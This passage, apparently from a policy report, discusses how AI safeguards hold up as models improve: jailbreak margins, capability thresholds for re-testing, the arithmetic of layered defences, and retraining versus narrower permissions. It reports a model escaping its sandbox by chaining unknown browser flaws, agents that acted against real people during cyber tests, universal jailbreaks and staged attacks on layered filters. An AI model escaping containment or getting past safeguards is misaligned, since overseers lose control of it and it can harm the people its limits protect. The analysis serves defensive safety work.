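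A margin also shrinks as attackers improve. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. If the effort needed to break a safeguard halved at the same pace, a 40-fold margin would last about three and a half years, but the two rates need not match, and one new method can eliminate the margin much sooner. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A margin stated in hours of expert work is no longer very informative against such a technique.

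Developers can build a margin into the safeguard too. The warehouse monitor could brake when a person is within four metres, though the rule requires it only at three. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a similar margin for a language model. The company sets its classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers, to block many cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary then gets answers only to these requests.

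This margin was soon tested in practice. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. By 12 June, the US government had learned of a bypass found by Amazon researchers and imposed export controls. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities, and concluded that the bypass had reached only the margin. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests. Anthropic had an interest in calling the bypass minor, but anyone can check whether older models produce the same results.

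Anthropic has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how many tasks they work for, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to discover. It later reported finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That finding is more informative than a count of jailbreaks, but readers also need to know how hard the testers searched.

### When to test again

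Many developers tie new safeguards or tests to capability thresholds, because old test results may not hold for a more capable agent. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds such thresholds in the policies of nine developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards to sufficiently reduce the risk from a model at the "High" level before deployment, and from one at the "Critical" level during development as well. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model it had placed at the Critical level, for cybersecurity. The company reruns jailbreaks from earlier test periods on each new model, which catches old flaws that have returned, and also attacks the model with its latest automated red team, which has some chance of finding new ones.

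Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has analysed publicly. If it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it must publish the analysis within 30 days. OpenAI has a similar commitment under EU rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reconsiders the reports on its most capable models at least every six months and revises them if further training changes a model's capabilities.

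These rules leave much to the developer's judgement. Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly" more capable. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let it keep its existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold, a phrase that sets no numerical margin.

Developers can also let computing power grow too much between tests. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* points out that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, fully emerged over a fivefold increase in computing power. It says another change could conceivably alter the risks within a threefold increase. A developer that tested only after larger increases could miss such a change.

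Thresholds also depend on tests that can still measure the agent. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built. A test that one model has completed can't show how much more capable the next model is.

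Testers usually learn less about a model than its users eventually will. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* endorses the argument that no small team can find every capability that internet users will find after release, so developers should set thresholds on the assumption that users will get more out of the model than testers did.

In August 2026, OpenAI postponed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it checked its safeguards on smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It started the large run on 28 August. Checking smaller runs first is more cautious, but this still means extrapolating from weaker agents to a stronger one.

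OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, but OpenAI treats that as a long-term aim. An older Transformer article, *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, quotes Geoffrey Irving of AISI, who wrote that nobody could yet build full safety cases for significantly more advanced models.

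### Stacking safeguards

Developers can also use several safeguards, or layers, so that an attacker must get past all of them. If each of n independent layers lets an attempt through with probability p, the attempt passes them all with probability pⁿ. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates how many attempts N give the attacker a chance L of at least one breach:

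N = ln(1 − L) / ln(1 − pⁿ).

For L = 50%, this gives:

| Layers | Attempts needed if p = 0.1 | Attempts needed if p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 69 | 7 |
| 3 | 693 | 25 |
| 5 | 69,314 | 285 |

At p = 0.1, each extra layer multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs by about ten. Lohn concludes that a few more layers of defence can offset an enormous increase in the number of attacks.

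Layers offer less protection against a more skilled attacker. An attacker that can raise p from 0.1 to 0.3 needs 27 times fewer attempts against three layers and 243 times fewer against five. The operator would need six layers instead of three to bring the number of attempts back to at least 693. An operator who measured p with a weak red team would use the middle column of the table when the right-hand column applied.

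The formula also assumes that the attacker learns nothing between attempts. An attacker that remembers how it got past each layer can defeat them one at a time. Lohn shows that it then needs an average of n(1 − p)/p failed attempts, which is 27 for three layers at p = 0.1 and 7 at p = 0.3. At p = 0.1, an extra layer adds only nine failed attempts.

Layers are more useful against such an attacker if the operator has a chance of noticing each failure. Lohn considers 15 layers, each with a 5% chance of letting an attempt through and a 5% chance that the operator notices an attempt. Lohn calculates that 100,000 separate attackers would together have less than a 5% chance of even one breach.

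That figure is far too low, because it assumes that every attacker needs the average number of attempts, which is 285. Some attackers are lucky and need far fewer, and with 100,000 attackers the lucky ones decide the outcome. If the operator notices each failed attempt with probability d, an attacker gets past all n layers unnoticed with probability

[p / (p + (1 − p)d)]ⁿ.

With Lohn's numbers, each attacker has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through, so the chance that at least one of 100,000 attackers does is 99%. The operator would need 22 layers to bring that below 5%, or 39 if stronger attackers doubled p to 10%. Lohn's broader point still stands, because tens of layers can hold off 100,000 attackers, but few real systems have 39 independent safeguards.

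Independence is hard to achieve. Suppose a tall parcel blinds all three of the robot's safeguards and appears in one attempt out of 100. At p = 0.1, the number of attempts needed for a 50% chance of a breach falls from 693 to 63, and an agent that chooses its own load needs only one attempt. Layered filters for language models can fail in a similar way. In *STACK*, a staged attack succeeded 71% of the time on a set of dangerous requests for which the filters had previously stopped every attack.

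Testing each layer separately won't reveal a shared weakness. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes early attempts to estimate how much risk remains, based on the individual controls, their combined effect and the infrastructure around them. The warehouse operator would also need to test the layers together, preferably with a red team told to find a single cause that would make every layer fail.

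### Retraining or narrower permissions?

Developers disagree about whether repeated attacks and retraining can keep safeguards effective against more capable agents. The alternative is to restrict what the agent can do and rely on safeguards that work equally well however capable it is.

Retraining has produced large improvements. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can also use each new model to strengthen their red teams before outsiders have access to it. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic plans to improve its internal red team until the team is better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants combined in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws.

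But no developer has shown that retraining removes every exploit. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. According to Developments Today's *The Agent Security Challenge*, OpenAI treats defence against prompt injection as a continuing arms race. Retraining also comes too late when the adversary is the contained agent, because the agent may find a weakness during training, before the developer has a finished model to attack the safeguards with.

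After serious incidents, organisations have relied heavily on narrower permissions. AISI had given its agents internet access because real attackers would have it. After some agents acted against real people, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, then restricted internet access and began monitoring runs in real time (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and network controls. It also restricted network and tool access for its more capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) includes isolated environments as a basic safeguard during research.

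These restrictions have drawbacks. Tests without internet access reveal less about what an agent could do with it. Monitoring takes about 20% more computing power, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

If software enforces narrower permissions, how well they hold also depends on the agent's strength. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them to escape its sandbox, the barrier meant to separate the browser from the rest of the computer. A sandbox that holds against one model may therefore fail against the next, just as a filter may. OpenAI writes that its monitoring can't replace good alignment as models become more capable.

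By contrast, if the warehouse robot's motor physically can't drive it faster than 0.45 metres per second, no policy can break the speed rule under the motor's own power, however long it trains. But each trip would take more than three times as long as at 1.5 metres per second.

The evidence favours retraining for failures that an operator can notice and repair, such as a jailbreak that reveals little of value. It is much weaker where a single failure would be unacceptable, because every safeguard that relied on retraining alone has failed at times. In those cases, the agent should lack the means to cause the harm, even if that makes it less useful. The warehouse operator could recover some of the lost speed by using a faster robot only in aisles that are physically closed to people.
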